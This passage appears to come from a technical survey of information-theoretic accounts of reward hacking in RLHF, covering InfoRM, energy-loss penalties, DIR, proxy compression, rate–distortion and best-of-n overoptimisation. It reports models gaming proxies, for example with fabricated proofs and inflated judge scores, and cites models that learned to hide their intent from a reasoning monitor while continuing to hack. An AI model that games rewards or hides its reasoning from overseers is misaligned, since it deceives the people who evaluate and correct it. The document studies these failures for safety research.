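The 2025 successor, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaces the clusters with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a code lies from the supervised model's average relative to the usual spread in each direction. A shift of 0.5 is half a standard deviation in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but five standard deviations where it is 0.1. If the codes are Gaussian, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives each response a p-value. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of responses with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01.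 About 1% of ordinary responses would fall below 0.01 by chance.

During training, the successor also subtracts a multiple of this distance from the reward. Unlike the usual KL penalty, this lets the policy change its wording freely as long as its codes stay in the familiar region. On harmlessness prompts with Llama 3 8B, InfoRM alone did no better than a standard reward model with a KL penalty, winning 25.1% of comparisons and losing 27.3%. With the distance penalty, it won 42.1% and lost 18.8%. MOP also stayed low, but this is weak evidence that reward hacking stopped, because training directly reduced the distance that MOP is based on.

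### Energy loss

Other researchers study how much information a response carries about its prompt. If a policy gives the same refusal to every prompt, the response carries 0 bits about the prompt. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, argue that reward hacking reduces this information because the policy drifts towards patterns that score well whatever the prompt.

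Their signal comes from the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. A hidden state's energy is the sum of the absolute values of its numbers. A layer's energy loss, ΔE, is the energy of its input minus the energy of its output, averaged over the tokens of a response. In the final layer of four language models, energy loss rose during reinforcement learning, and it was highest in responses that GPT-4 flagged as reward hacking. Their training method, EPPO, therefore subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the change in energy loss since the supervised stage. With Llama 3 8B on helpfulness prompts, EPPO won 59% of comparisons against standard training with a KL penalty and lost 11%.

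The claimed link to mutual information is the bound

I(X;Y) ≤ E[(ΔE + α)²] / (2σ²) + log √(2πσ²),

where X is now the prompt, Y is the response, σ is a positive constant, and α is the layer's average output energy minus its average input energy. Miao and colleagues infer that higher energy loss lowers this ceiling as long as ΔE is below −α. They acknowledge that above this threshold the ceiling rises instead, so the effect on relevance remains an open question.

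The problem is bigger than the paper suggests. By these definitions, −α is the average energy loss, so E[(ΔE + α)²] is its variance. If energy loss rises by the same amount for every prompt, the upper bound doesn't change. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a general rise in energy loss would make responses less relevant.

They offer a second theorem in which the upper bound on the information depends only on the energy of the final layer's output, which mostly falls during training. This fits the argument better, although the information can stay the same when its upper bound falls. Their direct evidence is that responses with excessive energy loss depended less on their context, as measured by how much harder the responses were to predict without it. But preserving information about the prompt doesn't make a response useful, since a policy that merely repeated the prompt would preserve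 all of it.

### Penalties on known biases

InfoRM penalises surplus information without specifying what it is. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object that this can't guarantee the removal of any particular bias. Their method, DIR, penalises biases that the designer has named. It maximises

I(P; X) − λ · I(P; B),

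where P is the reward model's predicted preference, X is again the prompt with both responses, and B is a feature such as which response is longer. Earlier methods penalised the Pearson correlation between reward and length, which can miss relationships that aren't linear.

DIR handles the first term with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. For the second, a small classifier learns to predict B from the reward model's hidden states, while training changes those states to make B harder to predict. The penalty is the classifier's average log-probability for the true B, minus its average for values of B from other pairs in the batch. If the classifier is accurate, the penalty is an upper bound on the information, though it can be loose. If the hidden states allow 90% certainty about B in every pair, they carry 0.53 bits about it, but the penalty is 1.27 bits.

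The correlation between score and length on the benchmark RM-Bench fell modestly, from 0.53 to 0.47. Under the Gaussian formula, this corresponds to a fall in mutual information from 0.24 to 0.18 bits. Llama 3.1 8B policies trained with DIR averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks, compared with 62.8% for those trained with InfoRM.

The source of the length bias is unclear, because the preferred responses in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones. Li and colleagues attribute the bias to the Bradley–Terry objective. Pretraining could also have caused it, or the longer responses in RM-Bench may sometimes be better.

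Li and colleagues showed that a small share of biased labels can make a reward model favour certain formatting. They added pairs of responses with identical content to the training set, and labelled the one in bold type or with a list as better. The bold examples made up 0.7% of the training set and the lists 1.4%. A standard reward model then preferred bold text in 89.0% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. Accuracy on one part of another benchmark, RewardBench, fell from 98.3% to 93.0% with DIR, but rose on three other parts.

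Penalising a feature is harder to justify when it is related to quality. Suppose the longer response really is better in 75% of pairs, and each response is equally likely to be the longer one. A perfect reward model would prefer the longer response 75% of the time. One whose predictions carried no information about length would prefer it only 50% of the time, so it would be wrong about at least 25% of pairs. A designer would want to remove the information about length that quality doesn't explain, I(P; B | r*), but measuring this requires r*. DIR's coefficient λ allows a compromise but doesn't determine the right one.

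### RLHF and DPO as estimators

*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, an anonymous ICLR 2026 submission, argues that RLHF raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the policy and a hypothetical model that produces the responses people prefer. This is the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which the MINE estimator also uses, and the reward model acts as its critic, T.

The derivation replaces the mismatched samples with an equal mixture of preferred and rejected responses. With one response of each kind, the estimate becomes

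ln σ(T(preferred) − T(rejected)),

which is the Bradley–Terry loss with its sign reversed. If the critic is instead the logarithm of how much more likely the policy is than the reference model to give a response, multiplied by β, the result is the objective of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

This explains why the two methods share a form, but it reveals little about mutual information. The logarithm of a probability is never positive and mutual information is never negative, so the one-pair estimate can't show that the mutual information is above zero. InfoRM's use of the same loss is more informative because it adds the entropy of the label.

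The meaning of mutual information between two policies is also unclear. If two identical policies answer the same prompt independently, their answers have zero mutual information given that prompt. A divergence is a better measure of similarity between policies.

The paper's most practical result concerns correct answers that the starting model rarely gives. The estimator's push towards an answer is proved to be at most proportional to the answer's probability under the policy, so an answer with a one-in-a-million probability gets almost no push. This may help explain why RLHF tends to strengthen abilities a model already has. But for reinforcement learning there is a simpler explanation, which is that a policy can't earn a reward for an answer it never samples.

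DPO has a related problem. If the preferred response is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, the gradient on its probability is 100 times smaller, and this imbalance grows in proportion as the rejected response becomes less likely. Because the two responses often share many tokens, training can push both probabilities down. The paper proposes MIO, which uses a different estimator. With β = 1, its loss raises the preferred response's probability until it is twice that under the reference model, and lowers it if it goes higher. The paper reports results on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks that are competitive with or better than those of existing methods.

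### Biases that predict the labels

None of these methods measures information about r*.

| Method | Variables whose mutual information it uses | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | Internal code and preference label; internal code and input text | Training the reward model |
| Energy loss (EPPO) | Prompt and response | Justifying a penalty on the policy |
| DIR | Predicted preference and input text; predicted preference and a named bias | Training the reward model |
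| Donsker–Varadhan analysis | Policy and an imaginary source of preferred responses | Explaining RLHF and DPO |

InfoRM comes closest, but its labels are themselves a proxy. Suppose the designer wants accuracy, and accuracy and length are again independent, but the labelers now check accuracy only half the time and otherwise choose the longer response. The table compares three possible codes at β = 0.1.

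| What the code records | Bits about the label | Surplus bits | Bottleneck score | Bits about accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which response is more accurate | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Which is more accurate and which is longer | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Which response is both more accurate and longer, if either is | 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.5 |

The bottleneck favours the last code, which gives length the same weight as accuracy and keeps only half the available information about what the designer wants. A standard reward model that fitted these labels perfectly would rank the pairs the same way, so the bottleneck doesn't create the bias. But the bottleneck does discard information that a designer could have used to correct the bias.

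Real reward models don't fit their labels perfectly, and the bottleneck seems to help in that case. Policies trained with InfoRM wrote shorter responses than those trained with a standard reward model, which suggests that the bottleneck removed some of the preference for length.

Li and colleagues tested a bias that predicts the labels. In 80% of training pairs, they added "Yes, you are right." to one response, choosing the preferred one 70% of the time. Within those pairs, the phrase carried 0.12 bits of information about the label. Adding it to the worse response in each test pair lowered the standard reward model's accuracy from 86.4% to 79.7%, InfoRM's from 86.4% to 84.0%, and DIR's from 87.2% to 86.2%. InfoRM's bottleneck reduced the damage from the bias. DIR reduced it further, but only because the researchers knew which bias to penalise.

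## Proxy rewards as lossy compression

Lossy compression makes a file smaller by discarding some of its information. A JPEG, for example, drops fine detail that people seldom notice. Wang and colleagues apply this idea to rewards in their Proxy Compression Hypothesis, arguing that reward hacking happens because developers compress a complicated objective into a simple score and then push a model to maximise that score.

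They write z for the features of an output that matter to people, such as its truthfulness, tone and safety. The true objective is a function of those features, r* = f(z), and so is the proxy, r̂ = C(z). They call C a compression operator because it gives many different outputs the same score. Outputs that share a score form an equivalence class. For example, a flawed proxy might put a valid proof and a fabricated argument in the same class.

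In their account, compression, optimisation and co-adaptation combine to produce reward hacking. Compression leaves blind spots, where an output's true value can fall while its score stays high. Optimisation pushes the policy into the blind spots because a high score is often easier to get there. For example, fabricating a proof takes less work than finding one. As developers update the evaluator and retrain the policy, the two adapt to each other, which can entrench the blind spots instead of removing them.

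Wang and colleagues borrow terms from information theory, but they describe the compression as a reduction from many dimensions to few and never measure it in bits. The reduction in dimensions can't be the whole problem, because the true objective r* also reduces z to a single number. If two proofs are equally good, a proxy that gives them the same score loses no information about their true value. The harm comes from giving the same score to outputs whose true values differ.

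### Where the bits are lost

Conditional entropy puts a number on the loss:

H(r*|r̂) = Σ p(s) H(r* | r̂ = s).

Each score s corresponds to one equivalence class, so the sum shows how much each class contributes.

Suppose half of a model's proofs are valid. A lenient checker passes every valid proof, but also half of the invalid ones. Three-quarters of all proofs pass, and a third of those are invalid. A pass therefore leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about validity, while a fail leaves none. The average loss is 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.69 bits per proof.

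A strict checker rejects every invalid proof, but also half of the valid ones. It also loses 0.69 bits, all on the proofs it rejects. Both checkers keep 0.31 bits, but only 67% of the proofs that pass the lenient checker are valid, compared with all of those that pass the strict one. Only the lenient checker would reward a policy trained to pass for fabricated proofs.

### Rate and distortion

Rate–distortion theory, Shannon's theory of lossy compression, takes the cost of errors into account. Let d(X, X̂) be the cost, or distortion, of using X̂ in place of X. The rate–distortion function gives the fewest bits that keep the average distortion within a limit D:

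R(D) = min I(X; X̂) over all X̂ with E[d(X, X̂)] ≤ D.

The rate is therefore a mutual information. For rewards, X is the true objective and X̂ is the proxy, and a natural distortion is the true value forgone by acting on the proxy:

d(r*, r̂) = max r*(y) − r*(ŷ),

where the maximum is over all available outputs y, and ŷ is the output that maximises r̂. Unlike mutual information, this distortion depends on which outputs the proxy favours and how much they are worth.

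Suppose a designer wants exactly one of eight outputs, each equally likely to be the one. The right output is worth 1 and the others 0, so the average distortion is the probability of choosing wrongly. Then

R(D) = 3 − h(D) − D log₂ 7 for D up to 7/8,

where h is the entropy of a yes/no variable, as before. Getting the output right every time takes 3 bits. Accepting a 10% chance of error reduces this to 2.25 bits, and accepting a 50% chance reduces it to 0.60. These are minimums, so a badly designed proxy could have 2.25 bits and be wrong far more often.

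Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, use a similar distortion for an agent that learns by trial and error. If the agent has hundreds of possible actions, it may not have time to find the best one, so it might do better to look for one that is good enough and takes fewer bits to identify. At each step, their agent chooses a target action Ã that minimises

I(E; Ã) + β · E[(r̄(A*) − r̄(Ã))²],

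where E is the unknown environment, A* is the best action and r̄ is an action's average reward. When β is 0, the agent acts at random. As β grows, its target approaches the best action. *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021) explains that each β corresponds to a slope of the rate–distortion curve, meaning the number of bits that one more unit of distortion would save. In the eight-output example, the slope at a 10% error rate is about 6, so accepting one more percentage point of error saves about 0.06 bits.

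Arumugam and Van Roy compared their agent with Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each action with the probability that it is the best. In simulations, including one with 250 actions, some values of β led the agent to the best action more efficiently than Thompson sampling. They also proved a bound on regret, the total reward lost over T rounds:

regret ≤ 2√(Γ · T · I(E; Ã)) + 2Tε.

Here Γ is an upper limit on the squared regret per bit, and ε is the typical shortfall of the target action. A target that requires a quarter as many bits halves the first term, but its shortfall adds 2ε every round. A simpler target is therefore most attractive when there are few rounds.

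Their agent observes real rewards, so it can estimate the distortion as it learns. A system trained on a proxy receives only r̂, so it can't tell how much true value it is forgoing. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses "distortion" in another sense, to compare the average utility an alignment method achieves for its users with the best it could have achieved.

### Equal bits, unequal losses

Suppose an AI system answers questions about a painkiller. Half of its answers state the maximum dose and, independently, half use plain language. Stating the dose is worth 10 and plain language is worth 1, so the four kinds of answer are worth 0, 1, 10 and 11. They are equally likely, so H(r*) is 2 bits. One proxy rewards only stating the dose, and another rewards only plain language. In the table, the system picks at random among the answers with the top score.

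| Proxy | Bits kept | Bits lost | Average value of the choice | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the dose, ignores the language | 1 | 1 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Checks the language, ignores the dose | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

Choosing an answer at random would lose 5.5 points of value on average. The bit about the dose therefore recovers 5 points, and the bit about the language recovers 0.5.

Counting bits is even more misleading when unsafe answers are rare. If 99% of answers state the dose, learning whether an answer states it provides only 0.08 bits of information on average. The proxy that ignores the dose then keeps 93% of the information about r*, and the one that checks it keeps 7%.

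In this case, average distortion also favours the proxy that ignores the dose, at 0.1 against 0.5. But squared distortion, which Arumugam and Van Roy use, gives more weight to large losses and reverses the order, at 1 against 0.5. The average also holds only if answers with the same score remain as common as before training. If the policy learns to leave out the dose because shorter answers are easier to write, the average distortion of the proxy that ignores it rises from 0.1 to 10, while the other proxy's can never exceed 1.

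### Whether compression causes reward hacking

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) builds on the hypothesis but argues that compression alone doesn't make hacking inevitable, because a single score can hold the whole ordering a task needs. For example, if r̂ = r* + c for some nonzero constant c, every score is wrong, but the proxy still ranks all outputs correctly. Wahi also distinguishes requirements that an evaluator omits from those it misvalues.

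We can divide distortion in much the same way. Let g(s) be the average true value of outputs with score s, as in the earlier recalibration, and let s_top be the highest score. Then

distortion = loss + misuse,

loss = max r* − max g(s), and misuse = max g(s) − g(s_top).

Loss is the value given up even when the score is used as well as possible. Misuse is the extra value given up by assuming that the highest-scoring output is the best. In the painkiller example, where half the answers state the dose, the proxy that checks only the language has a distortion of 5, all of it loss. If the proxy rewarded wordy answers instead, the distortion would be 6, with 5 from loss and 1 from misuse. In the earlier four-output example, all of the reversed proxy's distortion was misuse. Recalibration can correct misuse, but reducing loss requires new information.

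In one of Wahi's numerical examples, the proxy loses no information about the true value. Five outputs have true values of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and the proxy scores them 0, 0.45, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00. Each output has a different score, so the proxy keeps all 1.65 bits about the true value under the base distribution. But the output with the highest score has a true value of only 0.1, and the model produces it only 0.5% of the time. Best-of-n selection draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. As n grows very large, the average true value of the selected output approaches 0.1, compared with 0.31 for an output drawn without selection.

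Compression isn't necessary for a proxy to fail, because a reversed proxy loses no information. The hypothesis is more convincing when it is about function-level information, which a defender could argue is often lost when a proxy misvalues a requirement. For example, a reward model that gives plain language more weight than a safe dose, whatever the designer wants, carries no information about which of the two the designer prioritizes.

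Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, claim to prove that reward hacking is inevitable under any finite evaluation. Their agent divides limited effort among N dimensions of quality, but the evaluation covers only K of them. The agent responds partly to the evaluation and partly to the true objective, so it puts too little effort into the dimensions that the evaluation leaves out. For example, suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, but the evaluation covers only one. If the agent gives the unevaluated dimension half as much weight as the evaluated one, and quality is the square root of effort, it puts 80% of its effort into the evaluated dimension instead of 50%, and the total value falls by about 5%.

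The conclusion follows from the model, but Wang and Huang measure information in dimensions rather than bits. They assume that a signal with fewer dimensions than the quality must lose information. Yet their true objective is a single number, a weighted sum of all N dimensions, so an evaluator that reported this sum would have one dimension and cause no distortion. The distortion in their model comes from giving some dimensions no weight, which supports Wahi's objection.

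The evidence for the role of optimisation is stronger. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that the gap between coding agents' success on a proxy task and on the real one grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. But optimisation does harm only if the proxy misranks outputs that the optimiser can reach. If the proxy were the true reward plus a constant (r* + c), no amount of optimisation would favour a worse output.

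Hacking doesn't require co-adaptation either. Best-of-n selection can exploit a scorer's errors without changing the model or the scorer. Wahi also describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects hadn't changed. Co-adaptation is more useful for explaining why repairs can fail. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained against a monitor that read their written reasoning learned to hide their intent while continuing to hack.

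### Rubrics, separate scores and step-level rewards

Wang and colleagues recommend less compressed signals, such as rubrics, separate scores for different qualities, and rewards for individual steps. Such signals can raise the rate, lower the distortion, or both, but neither change guarantees the other.

A rubric is a list of criteria, and the reward is often the weighted share that a response satisfies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses

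r̂ = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where sₖ is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. Ten yes/no verdicts can carry up to 10 bits. With equal weights, however, their total has only 11 possible values and carries at most 3.46 bits, so adding up the verdicts discards much of the extra detail before it can affect training.

The training method can discard more information. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) considers two responses with two pass/fail rewards each. Whether the responses have totals of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2, GRPO turns them into −0.71 and 0.71, so when one response fails both tests, the other gains no more from passing both than from passing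 one. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that summing rewards before normalising them discards information about the trade-offs between them.

Liu and colleagues instead normalise each reward separately and add the results, which doubles the signal for a response that earns both. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, this raised accuracy by up to 6.3% compared with GRPO and kept more responses short. Preserving more of the reward signal evidently helped here, though it can't add information about qualities that none of the rewards measures.

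A proxy that carries less information about the true objective sometimes leads to better choices. Liu and colleagues found that models often pursue the easiest reward even when it has a low weight, and they recommend giving that reward only when the response does well enough on the harder one. Suppose the true value of an answer about a painkiller is 10 points for stating the dose plus 1 for plain language, but the proxy gives 1 for the dose and 2 for plain language. The four kinds of answer, with true values of 0, 1, 10 and 11, then score 0, 2, 1 and 3. These scores preserve all 2 bits when the four kinds are equally common, but a system choosing between the two middle answers would pick the one without the dose and lose 9 points of true value. If an answer earns the language points only when it states the dose, the scores become 0, 0, 1 and 3. The proxy then carries only 1.5 bits, but the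 system picks the answer with the dose.

A detailed rubric can still have high distortion if it leaves out part of the true objective. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on medical prompts with a strong AI verifier checking the rubric's criteria. When a panel of three leading AI models judged the results with the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, judges from the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. The paper attributes such reversals to qualities that rubrics fail to list, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness. AI judges are an imperfect gold standard, but using a strong verifier to check the listed criteria didn't prevent the reversal.

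*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar pattern in clinical consultation. Training raised the coverage score by five points, but appropriateness, which the researchers held out from training, fell by 28 points to less than half its starting level.

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) identifies two failures that roughly correspond to misuse and loss of information. When a rubric covers some qualities much more heavily than others, the policy favours those and the others decline, even though the rubric still measures them. When the rubric omits a quality altogether, a gap opens between the reward and the true quality of the responses. Xia and colleagues address the imbalance by comparing responses separately on each quality, which makes better use of information the rubric already provides. They infer criteria for the missing qualities from overall preference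 judgements, which can add information. They report that the separate comparisons made improvements more stable and that the added criteria generally led to better responses.

Step-level rewards could separate the valid proof from the fabricated one, because they check the reasoning as well as the answer. Pass/fail verdicts on ten steps could provide up to 10 bits instead of 1. But Wang and colleagues cite evidence that models trained to score steps give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same, and that policies can learn to write convincing steps that have no real connection to the final answer. Checking each step may therefore catch a careless fabrication but score a skilful one the same as a valid proof.

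## What happens when the proxy is optimised

Output-level mutual information describes how the proxy and the true objective are related under the reference distribution. Training a policy on the proxy, or picking the highest-scoring of many samples, changes the distribution of outputs, so proxy errors that were rare can become common.

### One output in a million

The earlier example had four equally likely outputs worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose a proxy scores each of them at its true value, but the model also produces a fifth output about once in a million draws. This output is worth 0, but a flaw in the proxy gives it the highest score, 4.

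The flaw doesn't reduce the mutual information. No other output scores 4, so a score of 4 implies a true value of 0. H(r*|r̂) is therefore 0, and the score contains all 2 bits of information about the true value. The correlation between score and value is above 0.9999, and the pairwise accuracy rounds to 100%.

Best-of-n selection gives these results:

| n | Chance of choosing the flawed output | Average score | Average true value |
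|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3.01 | 2.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The average proxy score keeps rising while the true value collapses. A developer who checked 10,000 outputs before optimisation would have a 99% chance of missing the flawed one.

As the penalty β shrinks, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leads to the same collapse. At β = 0.1, the best policy under the penalised objective produces the flawed output 8% of the time and has an average true value of 2.76. At β = 0.05, it produces the flawed output almost every time.

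Measuring the mutual information again after optimisation doesn't reveal the problem. Best-of-a-million sampling returns either an output worth 3 or the flawed one, and the proxy score still distinguishes them perfectly, so the mutual information equals the full 0.95 bits of remaining entropy. However, the correlation between the proxy score and the true objective has gone from almost 1 to −1.

The number of bits also doesn't determine when the decline begins. Wahi's five-output example has a second version, in which the proxy overrates the most common output instead of the rarest. Both proxies give every output a different score, so both carry all 1.65 bits. With the first proxy, best-of-8 raises the average true value from 0.31 to 0.68 before larger values of n lower it. With the second, best-of-2 already lowers it to 0.18.

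### What low conditional entropy guarantees

A small H(r*|r̂) provides a guarantee only to someone who uses the score to infer an output's value rather than maximising the score. Suppose the true value has a limited number of levels and H(r*|r̂) is h bits. For each score, a decoder guesses the most likely true value.

If the most likely value has probability p, the guess is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the uncertainty about the value is at least 2(1 − p) bits. Averaging over scores shows that the decoder is wrong on at most a fraction h/2 of the outputs in the reference distribution.

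Best-of-n selection multiplies the probability of any event by at most n, because the selected output is one of n draws and each draw has the original probability. The decoder is therefore wrong about the selected output with probability at most

nh/2.

The chance that the decoder is wrong about at least one of the n draws is at most nh/2. So a system that picks the draw with the highest decoded value gets the best of the n draws with probability at least 1 − nh/2.

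With h = 0.001 bits, the decoder errs on at most 5% of outputs after best-of-100, but this bound rises to 100% at n = 2,000. The bound is even less useful for proxies of ordinary quality. If a score predicts a pass/fail verdict correctly 99% of the time, and passes and failures are equally common, then h is 0.08 bits and the bound reaches 100% by n = 25.

The guarantee covers a recalibrated proxy with discrete values, not the raw score. In the one-in-a-million example h is 0, so the decoder is never wrong, whatever n is. It maps a score of 4 to a value of 0 and so avoids the flawed output, which a system that maximises the raw score would choose. But learning this mapping requires labelling an output that turns up once in a million draws. A developer who recalibrated on 10,000 outputs would probably have no data on a score of 4, and might infer from the other scores that it meant a value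 of 4.

For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the largest factor by which training raises any output's probability replaces n. If scores span a range of 1 and β is 0.1, that factor can be as large as 22,000.

### KL divergence as a measure of optimisation

Researchers usually use a policy's KL divergence from the starting model to measure how strongly it has been optimised. For best-of-n selection, this divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, or 3.6 nats for n = 100 and 12.8 nats for n = 1,000,000.

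Two policies with the same KL divergence can differ greatly in how often they produce a rare output. Best-of-60,000 has a KL divergence of about 10 nats when no outputs tie, and it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most 6%. A policy that concentrates on that event could raise it to 76% with the same divergence. A KL limit therefore allows a rare flaw to become much more likely than a limit on the number of samples does.

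Wahi gives a bound on the damage in terms of KL divergence. Let M be the width of the range in which the proxy's errors lie. Moving from the starting model to a new policy changes the average gap between proxy and true reward by at most

M · √(KL/2).

The bound is a tenth of M at 0.02 nats. At 2 nats, which best-of-20 can already reach, it equals M and no longer rules anything out. The bound depends on how large the errors can be, which can't be determined from the number of bits.

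### Measurements with a gold reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of the decline, made with GPT-3 models that are now obsolete. The team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold standard to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimised policies against the proxies.

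They set the starting policy's gold score to 0 and wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score then followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b are fitted to each proxy and method. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, for example, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 6.25 nats and falls to zero at 25 nats. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

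Larger proxies and more labels raised gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same stage of optimisation, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare methods. In their experiments, adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn this result may depend on the training settings.

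They also worked out what would happen if the proxy were the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise. Each extra point of proxy score would then raise the gold score by ρ² points on average, where ρ is the correlation between the two. At a correlation of 0.5, which is only 0.21 bits of mutual information, the gain is a quarter of a point, and the gold score never falls however hard the policy is optimised. So a proxy that shares few bits with the gold score can be safe to maximise if its errors have this form, even though the proxy in the one-in-a-million example shares every bit and is unsafe. Since the gold score did fall in the experiments, the real errors can't all have been of this kind.

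Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out labels would hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this at n = 1,000. They didn't measure mutual information, but held-out loss gives a lower bound on the bits a reward model provides about each label. Bits may therefore be a useful guide when comparing proxies built in the same way. The InfoRM results described earlier suggest that this doesn't extend to different training methods, because reward models with nearly equal accuracy led to quite different policies.

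The same curve fits DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of a gold score, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fit them with half the typical error of a quadratic.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which every possible response has an independent Gaussian true reward with standard deviation σ. A policy trained on M comparisons, with a KL budget of K nats, can then gain at most

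σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data reveal nothing about any other response, so the policy can't do better than choose the best relevant response among those 2M.

With p = 1, the data limit is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000. Collecting 500 times as many labels, which may provide 500 times as many bits, raises the limit by only 37%. Most of those bits concern responses that a well-optimised policy would never choose. The formula also suggests capping K near ln(pM), since a much larger K can't improve the guaranteed limit and gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

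Real reward models generalise to responses outside their data, which this theoretical model rules out, so the team tested the rule experimentally. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. It then measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

For the smallest proxy, a constant plus a multiple of √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, though statistical tests favoured √(ln M) for the two larger proxies. The pattern also held when noise changed about a third of the labels. If every pair were equally noisy, each label would then carry about 0.08 bits of information about the gold model's verdict.

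The evidence for slow growth is strong, but the cause of the growth is less certain. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the data set by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the gains could come from the variety of prompts as well as the number of comparisons.

### Hacking despite positive correlation

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether reward hacking can be blamed on proxies that were never closely related to the objective. They used nine hand-written proxies in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in a video game. They made the agents more capable, mainly by giving them larger networks. The true reward fell as a result for five proxies, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden.

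In the traffic example described earlier, where average speed is the proxy for a short commute, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. Small networks learned to merge smoothly. Larger ones stopped the joining cars, which kept the more numerous cars on the motorway moving but left the passengers in the joining cars stuck.

Pan and his co-authors measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of an agent early in training, and over 30 runs when its proxy reward was highest. Hacking occurred even when the correlation was clearly positive. The correlation was lower after training but still high, and only the merging example had a negative correlation among the environments they tested. That example also had the worst hacking, while very highly correlated pairs had none, so the correlation was informative about hacking. With 30 runs, however, the estimate is imprecise.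 A measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.17 to 0.73.

The proxy and the true value can be highly correlated after training even if the true value has fallen a lot, because correlation doesn't depend on averages. If training lowered the true value of every run by 5 points, the correlation between proxy and true value across runs would stay the same, and so would the mutual information. A developer who measures the proxy again on the optimised policy therefore also needs to compare the policy's average true value with the starting model's.

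### A guarantee based on correlation

Unlike mutual information, correlation can support a guarantee about the raw score. Laidlaw and colleagues prove one for any proxy that has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward under a base policy. For a single choice of output, it is

true gain / σ ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain / σ̂ − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the base policy, and σ and σ̂ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy π has moved:

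χ² = Σ π(y)² / π_base(y) − 1.

It penalises making a rare output common far more heavily than KL divergence does. The bound also applies only if the base policy can produce every output that the new policy produces.

In the one-in-a-million example, 1 − ρ² is about 0.000013. For best-of-100, χ² is 3, and the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 1.49 (the actual gain is 1.50). For best-of-a-million, χ² is about 400,000. The proxy gain is then too small to offset the penalty, and the bound allows a loss of 0.40, which matches the actual loss.

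If proxy and true reward are jointly Gaussian under the base policy, with correlation ρ, then √(1 − ρ²) equals 2^(−I), where I is their mutual information in bits, so each additional bit halves the penalty term. In this case mutual information does give a guarantee about optimisation, because the Gaussian assumption and a positive correlation rule out a reversed proxy.

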